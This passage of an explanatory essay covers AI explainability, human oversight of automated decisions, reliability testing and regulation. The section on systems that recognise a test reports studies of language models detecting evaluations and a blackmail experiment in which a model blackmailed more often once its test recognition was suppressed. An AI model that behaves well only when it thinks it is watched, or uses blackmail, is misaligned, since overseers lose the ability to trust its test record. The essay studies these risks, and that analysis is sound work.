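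Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared scores with examples. They asked people to guess either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or what job someone had from a short biography. Sometimes people saw the AI's answer with LIME scores for each fact or word. At other times they saw two similar people from the training data, with the AI's answer and the true answer for each. The AI was right on 62.5% of the cases. People were right this often:

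| Task | No AI | AI with scores | AI with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Job | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

The examples seem to have worked by showing people that the AI did badly on similar cases, even if they didn't know why. When the AI was wrong, people reached the right answer in 20 of 23 cases if it had also been wrong about both examples, but in only 9 of 33 if it had been right about both. The true answers also gave people new information about incomes and jobs, so part of the improvement may have had nothing to do with understanding the AI.

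The study had only 26 participants, most of whom knew a lot about machine learning, and Chen and colleagues call their figures exploratory. They also mention an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin in which examples did worse than scores, though that experiment used different examples and tasks. The result is best treated as a promising idea about what to show people.

Sources, contradictions and past mistakes all make an answer easier to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes related work that found explanations stop people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. The experiments in that work used mazes, where anyone can see whether the route an AI draws crosses a wall. A loan officer given a list of scores for an applicant has no equally easy way to check the AI's answer.

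### The cases that automation leaves for people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper difficulty in her 1983 paper on industrial plants, *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, who therefore get the hardest cases. But operators used to learn how to handle hard cases by doing easy ones. Once the machine does the easy ones, their skill fades, and the next generation may never acquire it.

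Bainbridge also pointed out that a company often installs a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. If the machine processes more facts in less time than the operator can, she can't check its decisions as they happen. She also can't stay attentive for long when almost nothing goes wrong.

Some recent evidence suggests that skills do fade. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies. Before their clinics introduced an AI that points out growths, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of procedures. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI. Bainbridge would have predicted this drop, but the doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other changes over the same period may have contributed to it.

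An explanation can't replace lost skill, because the overseer needs that skill to see what is wrong with the explanation. Chen and colleagues describe a study of child welfare workers in which less experienced staff followed risk scores more closely, while senior staff did more of their own screening. If junior staff always start with the score, it isn't obvious how they will learn to do that screening themselves.

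### What the 737 MAX pilots weren't told

Boeing's 737 MAX is a well-known case of a system's makers knowing something its operators didn't. The aircraft had a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the regulator's agreement, because it expected pilots to recognise any malfunction as a familiar kind of fault and correct it within seconds.

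On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The captain raised the nose more than twenty times, and each time MCAS pushed it down again. The plane crashed and killed all 189 people aboard. The same plane had malfunctioned in the same way the day before, but its crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, had cut the power to the motor that MCAS controlled and landed safely. Neither crew had heard of MCAS, so the pilots who landed safely had found the right switch without knowing why they needed it.

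Boeing then told airlines about MCAS. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of failure occurred on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and the crew cut the power to the motor that moves the tail. By then the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail with the hand wheel. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died. American investigators thought the crew should also have controlled the plane's speed.

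The second crew had the explanation that the first crew lacked, but it wasn't enough. Boeing made the aircraft safer by changing MCAS, which now compares two sensors, activates only once for each event and can't overpower the pilots.

### Judges in Virginia

Overseers may also override a machine for reasons unrelated to its mistakes. Since the early 2000s, Virginia has given judges a risk score for people convicted of certain nonviolent crimes. A worksheet adds up points for facts such as age, sex and criminal record, so judges can see how the score works. The state recommends an alternative to jail or prison for people with low scores, but judges can ignore the recommendation.

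Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied the results in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. One reason was that the worksheet gave young people high scores because they reoffend more, while judges continued their traditional practice of treating youth as a reason for mercy.

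The judges could have understood every line of the worksheet and still thought that a nineteen-year-old deserved another chance, so their decisions don't show that they misunderstood the score. Lumbroso describes a racial pattern in how judges used their discretion when scores were identical. The state didn't require judges to record their reasons in a form that someone else could assess, so researchers found the pattern only by analysing many cases together.

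### Does a human overseer make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes his complaint that they rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green argues that the rules let an agency adopt a flawed algorithm it couldn't otherwise defend, because an official will check each decision. The agency can then blame the official when a decision turns out badly. The experiments above make his worry plausible, since they suggest that the official will miss many mistakes.

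Wilson and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were in decision tasks. Combining them made the results worse when the AI was better than the people and improved them otherwise. If this pattern holds, the accuracy argument for human oversight gets weaker as the machine improves.

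Accuracy isn't the only reason to have an overseer, though. The people who overrode 40% of the wrong advice prevented some harm, and an applicant may want a person who can listen to her and answer for the result. Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the proposed oversight works. This shifts the burden of proof to the agency, which has more power to change the system than the official who checks its output.

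### Designing better oversight

Most of the failures above happened under poor conditions, so they don't show that people can't oversee machines. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of four conditions that an effective overseer must meet: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own attention and actions, and an intention to do the job well. Explanations address only the need for knowledge. The Ethiopian Airlines crew knew about MCAS but lost the power to correct it, and a bored loan officer may have all the knowledge and power he needs but still not pay attention.

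Faas and colleagues also asked small groups of experts to check an AI's grading of students' tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as looking for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops produced ideas for better screens, but didn't measure whether overseers would catch more mistakes with them.

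*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes two main ways designers have tried to reduce overreliance. They can help people understand the AI and how reliable it is, or they can make people consider the evidence themselves, for example by asking for their own answer before they see the machine's. The second approach seems to have better support. It fits the experiment in which people estimated the prices of flats first, and Chen and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and others in which slowing people down made them rely on the AI more appropriately. People liked those designs less because they took more effort, so a company that chooses its software by customer satisfaction will probably choose a less effective design.

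Making people do more of the work has other drawbacks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested two kinds of help on questions about which the AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right, but had no significant effect when it was wrong. Giving people smaller parts of the question without the AI's answers avoided this imbalance, but partly because people lost the benefit of good advice. When the AI was right, they did 25.1 points worse with the smaller parts than with the top two answers, and therefore worse than with no help.

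An organisation can measure how often its own overseers catch mistakes. Airports project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage and record whether the screener notices. The lender could slip fifty applications with known mistakes into the officer's queue each month, and correct them before any applicant is affected. If he caught only nineteen, most of the network's other mistakes would probably be getting past him too, however good the explanations were. The lender could then show him past cases, or ask for his verdict before he sees the network's, and count how many mistakes he catches.

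## Can a record of good performance stand in for understanding?

The lender can also count the network's own mistakes. If the network has been right about thousands of applicants, perhaps nobody needs to know how it works. Kroll prefers careful validation to explanation for a similar reason. Doctors have long relied on the same idea. As Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* (2026) points out, millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin over more than 70 years, though nobody yet fully understands how it works.

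In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used cases like this to defend opaque systems in medicine. Doctors have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it works. London thinks careful testing is often a better reason to use a treatment than a theory about how it works, because medical theories are often wrong. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they thought this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that it didn't. Researchers also hoped that beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a trial early because the people taking the supplements got more cancer.

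London therefore objects to any general rule that medical software must be explainable. If an opaque program misses 5 of every 100 tumours and a readable one misses 10, a hospital that insists on the readable one will miss five more in every 100. Doctors may not notice the additional misses. London wrote in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at such tasks and underestimate statistical methods.

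The readable program could still be better for patients if doctors were good at correcting it. For example, if they caught seven of its ten misses but only one of the opaque program's five, they would overlook three tumours with the readable program and four with the opaque one. However, the experiments on flat prices and beer reviews give little reason to expect this.

A drug is also easier to test than a network, because the tablet a patient takes next year will contain the same molecule as the tablets in the trial. The lender may retrain its network every month, and each retraining produces a slightly different network with no performance record of its own.

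### Reliable but not transparent

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a more general version of London's view. They argue that a doctor can be justified in believing what a reliable program reports even if nobody can follow how the program reached it. They also doubt that explanations solve the problem. If the lender buys a tool to explain its network, the loan officer needs a reason to trust the tool, which may be just as hard to follow as the network. He would then need a reason to trust any explanation of the tool.

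This is a good argument against relying on a separate explaining tool, but it doesn't apply to the lender's original three-term rule, which the officer can read for himself.

Durán and Jongsma don't think a program's reliability is enough to decide how to act on its findings. A doctor may be right to believe a program's finding that a tumour is malignant, but she still has to decide whether to operate on a 90-year-old patient who dreads hospitals.

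Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) explains why a high test score isn't enough for reliability. His example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a common measure of accuracy, which means that, given a random person from each group, it would rate the criminal as more likely to be one about 95 times in 100. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, it did no better than chance, so the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

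Durán thinks nobody should believe that a person is a criminal because a network classified their photograph that way, however well the network scores. Critics have suggested that the network mostly learned to tell frowns from faint smiles, because the photographs of criminals and non-criminals came from different sources. If so, it would have passed another test with new photographs from those same two sources.

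Durán therefore says that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". He wants evidence that a program will usually be right across an appropriate range of cases. That evidence includes the program's test results, how its makers built and maintained it, and whether experts in the subject accept its methods. People trust microscopes partly because their makers built them using the laws of optics. So even on Durán's account, somebody needs to understand the design, including where the data came from, though he thinks people can do without understanding the mechanism.

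### Do people ask more of machines than of each other?

Loan officers made the lender's decisions before the network did, and nobody could inspect the workings of their brains. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that people hold machines to a higher standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. They quote a researcher who says that human credit checkers are more likely to approve a well-groomed young applicant than a dishevelled one. A checker could give a respectable reason for either decision, but people are unreliable judges of what caused their own choices.

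Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to explanations, but they think a machine's explanation should resemble the kind people give each other, usually a few sentences about what counted most. They borrow an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that we can often explain and predict a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. For example, we say that a chess program moved its queen because it wanted to protect a rook, without mentioning its code.

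In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) respond with the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. In Dennett's terms, the aircraft's flight-control software, MCAS, "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. This explanation doesn't mention that MCAS relied on a single sensor, which is what the engineers needed to know to fix it. Engineers can change a machine's design much more easily than anyone can rewire a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh think this control makes people more responsible for what the machine does, and so justifies a higher standard for machines.

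They also doubt that every network has anything like beliefs. An image network might recognise dogs partly by raising one pixel's value to the seventh power, dividing by the cube of another's, and multiplying by two more terms. The resulting number doesn't correspond to any belief about dogs. This objection is weaker if Cammarata is right that most neurons have a function that can be described, but he too has found some that he can't explain.

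A newer argument in favour of machines is that an overseer might one day be able to check a model's actual reasoning. When an official refuses a disability claim, nobody can check whether the reasons she gives are her real ones, and she may not know herself. Caputo (2026) writes in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that AI systems are "mechanistically inspectable in ways that human brains are not", though he accepts that current techniques give only limited insight into large models.

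Caputo's point can also justify a higher standard for machines. If the lender could inspect its network at a reasonable cost, it would have less excuse for not doing so. Günther and Kasirzadeh make a similar argument.

People also know far more about how other people fail than about how machines do. A learner can pass a driving test in forty minutes while showing almost nothing about how they would handle snow, a burst tyre or a child running into the road. The test still works fairly well because examiners have met many other people and can guess how someone who drives sensibly in town will react elsewhere. A network that passed the same test might not recognise a child in a dinosaur costume. People therefore need a longer record to trust a machine than to trust a person, and statisticians can calculate how long it must be.

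### The rule of three

Suppose the lender tests its network on 3,000 randomly chosen applications with known correct answers, and the network makes no mistakes. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If it failed on 0.1% of applications, it would get each one right with probability 0.999, and the chance of 3,000 correct answers in a row would be:

0.999^3000 ≈ 0.0497

A clean run would therefore happen less than 5% of the time if the failure rate were 0.1% or more. Statisticians say the lender can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. A shortcut called the rule of three estimates this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases in a failure-free run. If the network had made one mistake, the lender would have needed about 4,740 cases to support the same claim.

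| Claim about the failure rate | Testing needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 cases | 300 cases |
| Below 1 in 1,000 cases | 3,000 cases |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 cases | 3,000,000 cases |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000,000 hours | 3,000,000,000 hours, or about 342,000 years |

Drug trials have the same limit. If a drug has a fatal side effect in one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that no cases will occur in a trial that gives it to 3,000 people, so doctors need to keep reporting side effects after a drug is on sale.

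The last row of the table is close to what engineers have traditionally wanted from software that could crash an aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before it failed. Testers could shorten the wait to 114 years by running 10,000 copies, but they could rarely afford more than ten.

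Fixing faults found during the tests doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli took data on six programs whose failure rates had fallen as programmers removed bugs, and assumed each would keep improving at the same pace. They calculated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

These figures are for software that receives about ten inputs a second, as flight controls do. A system that receives one input a day could meet the same target after about 16 months of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. Butler and Finelli warn that slower systems usually take longer to test on each input. A popular chatbot could also handle three billion requests in a few days, but somebody would have to check all the answers.

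Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". Even a modest figure may be worth knowing. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that people can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. People who only follow a standard when they could have measured reliability may miss chances to reduce risk.

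### Changed conditions

The rule of three assumes that future cases will resemble the test cases. Suppose 30 of the lender's 3,000 test applications came from self-employed people. The network got all 30 right, but 30 correct decisions support only the claim that its failure rate for this group is below about 10%. If a recession then pushes many people into self-employment and they become 30% of applicants, the overall failure rate could be about 3%, thirty times the limit the lender thought it had established.

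Moving a system to a new place can have the same effect. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used program that warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program missed two thirds of the sepsis cases in the records of nearly 28,000 patients at one American hospital system, although its developer had reported much better results.

A decision can also change the conditions that made a prediction accurate. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The data supported this because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the network to choose whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the care that was keeping them alive. Tests on past patients would not have revealed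 the danger, because those with asthma had received that care.

London answers that the network accurately predicted the risk of death under existing practice, and that hospitals should use it only to predict that risk. This is fair, but somebody has to notice what the network is predicting. In this case, researchers noticed because a readable model trained on the same data had learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk.

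The lender's own record has a large gap, because the lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Suppose the network approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 590 of them repay, which looks like a 98% success rate. Nobody knows how many of the other 400 would have repaid, so the network may have been right about anywhere from 590 applicants, if all 400 would have repaid, to 990, if none would have. The lender could narrow this range by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants whom the network would reject, and accepting some losses.

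### Copies that fail together

Engineers often protect a machine against a broken part by installing three and taking the majority output. If three programs each fail once in a million runs and their failures are unrelated, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. If they always fail on the same inputs, the majority output will be wrong once in a million runs, as often as with a single program.

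John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 programs that different people had written separately from the same specification, and ran each on a million inputs. According to Butler and Finelli, the programs failed on about 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been unrelated. The programmers presumably found the same parts of the problem hard.

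Testers can easily miss the tendency of different versions of a program to fail together. Butler and Finelli give an example in which versions fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were unrelated. Someone who tested them for a hundred years would probably never see it happen.

Copies of one trained network are more likely to make the same mistakes than Knight and Leveson's programs were, because the copies are identical. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, a good applicant who tries all three has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being refused by all of them. If all three use the same network, the chance is one in ten. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so no lender would find the problem by checking its own record.

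### Systems that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run their pollution controls fully only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cars had passed their laboratory tests, so repeating those tests would only have made regulators more confident, wrongly, that the cars met the limits.

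Engineers at Volkswagen wrote that behaviour deliberately, but a language model might learn something similar in training without anyone intending it. Joe Needham and colleagues measured part of this risk in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, scored 0.83 on the measure that Wu and Zhang used for faces, where 0.5 is chance. People scored 0.92. More capable models released since then may well be better at telling the two apart.

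A model that can recognise a test when asked won't necessarily act on that recognition while being tested. The blackmail experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is better evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. By the rule of three, 180 ordinary runs without blackmail would support a rate below about 1.7%. But the rate rose to about 7% when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, so the runs without blackmail may have been a poor guide to how the model would behave in real use.

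Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does. If it passes all 3,000 tests it is given, only 300 of them are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. Provided those 300 are otherwise typical, they support a failure rate below 1%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 would support. The testers wouldn't know which 300 they were, or whether the model had recognised 90% of the tests or 99.9%.

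Testers can make tests more realistic, for instance by copying real requests, and keep checking the model once people are using it. They can also look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test, as in the blackmail experiment, but then they need some understanding of the mechanism to judge how far to trust the record.

### Rudin's alternative

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people often accept opacity when they don't need to. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), she argued that for decisions such as bail and parole, people should use models they can read. Her best-known comparison is between COMPAS and a list of rules that a computer had learned from data on arrests in Florida:

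1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list and COMPAS, which has a proprietary formula, were each right roughly two times in three. Anyone can see that the list predicts an arrest for a man of 20 with no record but not for a man of 24 with three offences, and a defence lawyer could object to that in court. With COMPAS, even a simple error can be hard to challenge. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form after a parole board refused to release him, but he couldn't find out how much it had affected his score.

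The comparison is strong evidence against COMPAS but weaker evidence against trained networks, since COMPAS is opaque mainly because its maker keeps the formula secret. Rudin claims more broadly that readable models often do about as well as opaque ones when the data come in columns with clear meanings, such as age and previous offences. The lender's data are like this, so it should at least try a readable model before buying a network.

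The case for models that people can read is much harder to make for images and language. A rule about one pixel is useless for finding a tumour that could be anywhere in the picture. Rudin and her colleagues have built image networks that display similar parts of earlier pictures to explain an answer, but these still use an ordinary network to judge what is similar. Zerilli and colleagues say that deep networks tend to outperform models that people can inspect. No readable model writes or translates as well as a leading language model, and the readable ones that OpenAI's researchers trained needed far more computing power than ordinary models of equal ability.

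Rudin and London disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. One rule Rudin proposes would forbid an opaque model only where a readable one performs equally well, and London could accept that because it would leave no patient worse off. They would still disagree about how much accuracy is worth giving up for a model that people can check. Both would also have to test the readable model, since the Florida list is wrong about one defendant in three even though a person can understand all four of its lines.

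### Decisions that a record can cover

Chess engines have earned trust on their record alone. Asimov Press notes that players trust them even when their moves make no sense to people. Every game has a definite result, the rules don't change, an engine can play thousands of games overnight, and nobody is hurt when it loses. Spam filters come close to meeting these conditions, because users can check the spam folder and report mistakes.

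A good record could stand in for understanding when a program screens photographs for eye disease. Researchers can check its answers against a thorough examination of the same patients and count how many cases the program and doctors each miss. A hospital relying on that record would have to use the program on patients similar to those in the test, and test it again after every update.

The lender's managers might hope to rely on their network more than its record justifies. A failure rate of one in a thousand may be acceptable if a refused applicant can appeal and get a loan a week later. But the lender would need to test each important group of applicants separately, lend to some people the network would refuse to see whether they repay, and start a new record whenever it retrained the network.

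A record of good performance alone can't justify handing over a decision, such as controlling a flight or launching a weapon, if one failure could kill hundreds of people and the acceptable failure rate is far too low to measure. It also isn't enough for a capable language model that works for days with little supervision and may recognise when it is being tested. In these cases, people need another reason for confidence, such as a proof about the software, a physical device that blocks the worst outcome, or knowledge of what the model is doing internally.

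## What do law and certification require before a decision is handed over?

Lawmakers, regulators and judges have had to decide what somebody must know before people rely on a machine for a decision that could do serious harm. Their answers differ a great deal:

| Rules | Kind of understanding | Who must have it | What happens if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | A single decision | The person affected, with the company's help | Court orders, fines or compensation |
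| EU AI Act | Behaviour and single decisions | The overseer and the person affected | Fines, but mostly not before December 2027 |
| Aircraft software standards | Design and mechanism | The maker, who must show the regulator | The regulator refuses approval |
| US guidance on bank models | Design and behaviour | The bank's own experts | Often nothing |
| English criminal evidence | None, until someone produces evidence of a fault | In practice, the defendant | The court assumes the computer worked |

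### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian woman wanted a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had found that she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that showed very good credit. The EU's Court of Justice describes her case in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

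CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. A company can still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

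Dun & Bradstreet had only supplied a score, and the phone operator had turned CK down. But Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that in an earlier case, in 2023, the Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself if another company "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the scoring company could deny having made a decision, even though the company relying on the score might know nothing about the logic behind it.

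An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't explained itself properly. The company provided nothing more, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided it had done enough. CK sued again, and the court appointed an expert. He thought CK should get the formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different facts counted the same. He also wanted the company to list other scores it had produced with the same rule over a year, so that she could check all this.

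The Court of Justice held that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data, concisely and in terms she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this requirement. The company must give her an explanation even if the procedure is complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

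The lender could meet this standard by telling the applicant who scored 3, "You would have got the loan if you had missed one payment instead of two." She would then understand that one decision. But if a network had used three thousand facts about her, the lender would have to choose which changes to mention. It might tell her that she would have got the loan if she were ten years older, which may be true but useless to her.

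The words "actually applied" also seem to require a faithful explanation, and CK couldn't easily tell whether she had been given one. If a company claims that the details are trade secrets, the CJEU requires it to show them to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled out an Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases. The regulator or court would still need someone who could compare the explanation with the system.

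A company that violates these rights can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the Court of Justice ruled on CK's phone contract dispute more than five years after the Austrian court had first agreed with CK.

Article 22 also has a large gap, because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The lender could ask its loan officer to approve each of the network's decisions. Regulators would still treat the decisions as automated if he just clicked "approve", but not if he really weighed each case. The experiments on overreliance make it hard to be confident that anyone, including the officer himself, could tell which he was doing.

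### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including credit scoring and the selection of job applicants. It puts duties on both the makers of high-risk systems and the organisations that use them.

Article 13 requires makers to build a high-risk system so that its users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known limits and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. Article 14 requires makers to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers should be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system. They should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. When police or others use AI to identify people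 remotely by their faces, two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

These articles mostly require an understanding of behaviour. A network that nobody can read could probably comply if its makers knew when it tended to be wrong and said so clearly. That requirement is sensible, but the Act's phrase "sufficiently transparent" leaves a lot of room for argument. Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to measure how many mistakes the overseer catches.

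Article 86 gives a person affected by an individual decision the right to have the organisation that used the system explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions made *on the basis of* a system's output, so the lender can't avoid it by having an officer approve them. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it should be most useful to people the GDPR leaves out because their decisions weren't based "solely" on automated processing.

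The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, but it depends on the same list of high-risk uses and will probably have little effect before December 2027. Once the duties apply, breaking them can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

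The Act also generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that retrains its network every month might reasonably ask whether retraining counts as a significant design change, since an engineer could say it changes only the parameters.

### Tracing a line of code to its reason

Aviation regulators ask for much more knowledge of how the system works. Airliner makers usually follow DO-178C, a standard the industry published in 2011. It sorts software into five levels by the worst thing a failure could cause. For level A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, developers have to meet 71 objectives.

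Much of the work consists of tracing each piece of code to a reason for having it. A simplified example is a warning that the plane is about to land with its wheels up:

1. Engineers decide what the aircraft needs, which is to warn the crew in time.
2. They write a requirement for the software, such as "sound the alarm if the wheels are up and the plane is either below 500 feet or has its flaps set for landing".
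3. They break this into requirements so detailed that a programmer can write code directly from them.
4. Reviewers check that the code meets every requirement and that all of it traces back to one.
5. Testers write tests from the requirements, and then measure which parts of the code the tests exercised.

At level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough for the alarm:

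| Wheels up | Below 500 feet | Flaps set for landing | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in the wheels, the first and third only in height, and the last two only in the flaps. A rule with twenty conditions has more than a million combinations, but testers might need only 21 tests of this kind. If some code never runs during testing, the developers have to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the code shouldn't be there.

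This method preserves the kind of reasons that Naur's programmers took with them when they left, as far as anyone can write them down. It doesn't ensure that the reasons are good. The software that pushed down the nose of the 737 MAX met Boeing's requirements, but the requirements were flawed. The standard also doesn't require a measured failure rate, because the acceptable rate is too low to verify by testing. Regulators accept evidence of careful work instead.

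A trained network breaks the chain at step 3. "Recognise a runway" is a good requirement, but nobody knows how to divide it into smaller ones that a programmer could write as code, which is why people train networks to do it. No engineer can say which requirement an individual parameter, such as one with the value 0.0137, meets.

Checking that tests run every line of code also loses most of its meaning for a neural network. The code mainly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so a single photograph might run every line. A network filled with random numbers would pass the same check even though it couldn't find a runway.

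The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out a replacement, which it calls learning assurance, in a 2024 concept paper, and proposed draft rules in November 2025. Developers would trace requirements to data as well as to code. They would define the conditions in which the network may operate, show that the training and test data cover those conditions, and check that the network does well on new data and when its inputs change slightly. They would also check that it behaves the same way on the aircraft's own computer, and monitor it in flight for inputs outside the permitted conditions.

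EASA also distinguishes the explanations that engineers and accident investigators need from those that pilots need. A pilot must get the right amount of detail at the right moment, which may be very little during a landing.

EASA would accept strong evidence about the design and behaviour where developers can't explain the mechanism in the usual way. This looks like the best option available, but the amount of testing grows quickly with the number of conditions. If a runway detector has to cope with five kinds of light, four kinds of weather, six distances and five angles of approach, there are 600 combinations to test. By the rule of three, supporting a failure rate below one in 1,000 in each combination takes 3,000 images without a mistake, or 1.8 million images in total. A failure rate of one in 1,000 is still far too high for software that could crash a plane. So EASA has started with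 systems that assist or work alongside people. A conventional program could also check the network's output and overrule it, if someone can write down what a dangerous output looks like.

EASA assumes that the network has stopped learning before approval, which avoids the lender's problem with monthly retraining. Caputo wants something similar for American government agencies, which have reported 3,611 uses of AI and classified 445 of them as high-impact. An agency would keep a dossier on each system's purpose, tests and versions. If an update effectively changed the rule the system applies, the agency would have to follow the legal process for changing a rule.

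### American banks and their models

Banks used mathematical models for important decisions long before they used neural networks, and American supervisors issued joint guidance on these models in 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026, and the two other main bank regulators adopted the same new version. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it had also withdrawn its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

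The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, recommends what it calls effective challenge. Throughout a model's life, it should be examined by people who know enough to criticise it, are independent enough to do so honestly, and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. An analyst without that standing could find that the lender's formula sets no limit on the credit it gives for years at one address, and her manager could ignore her.

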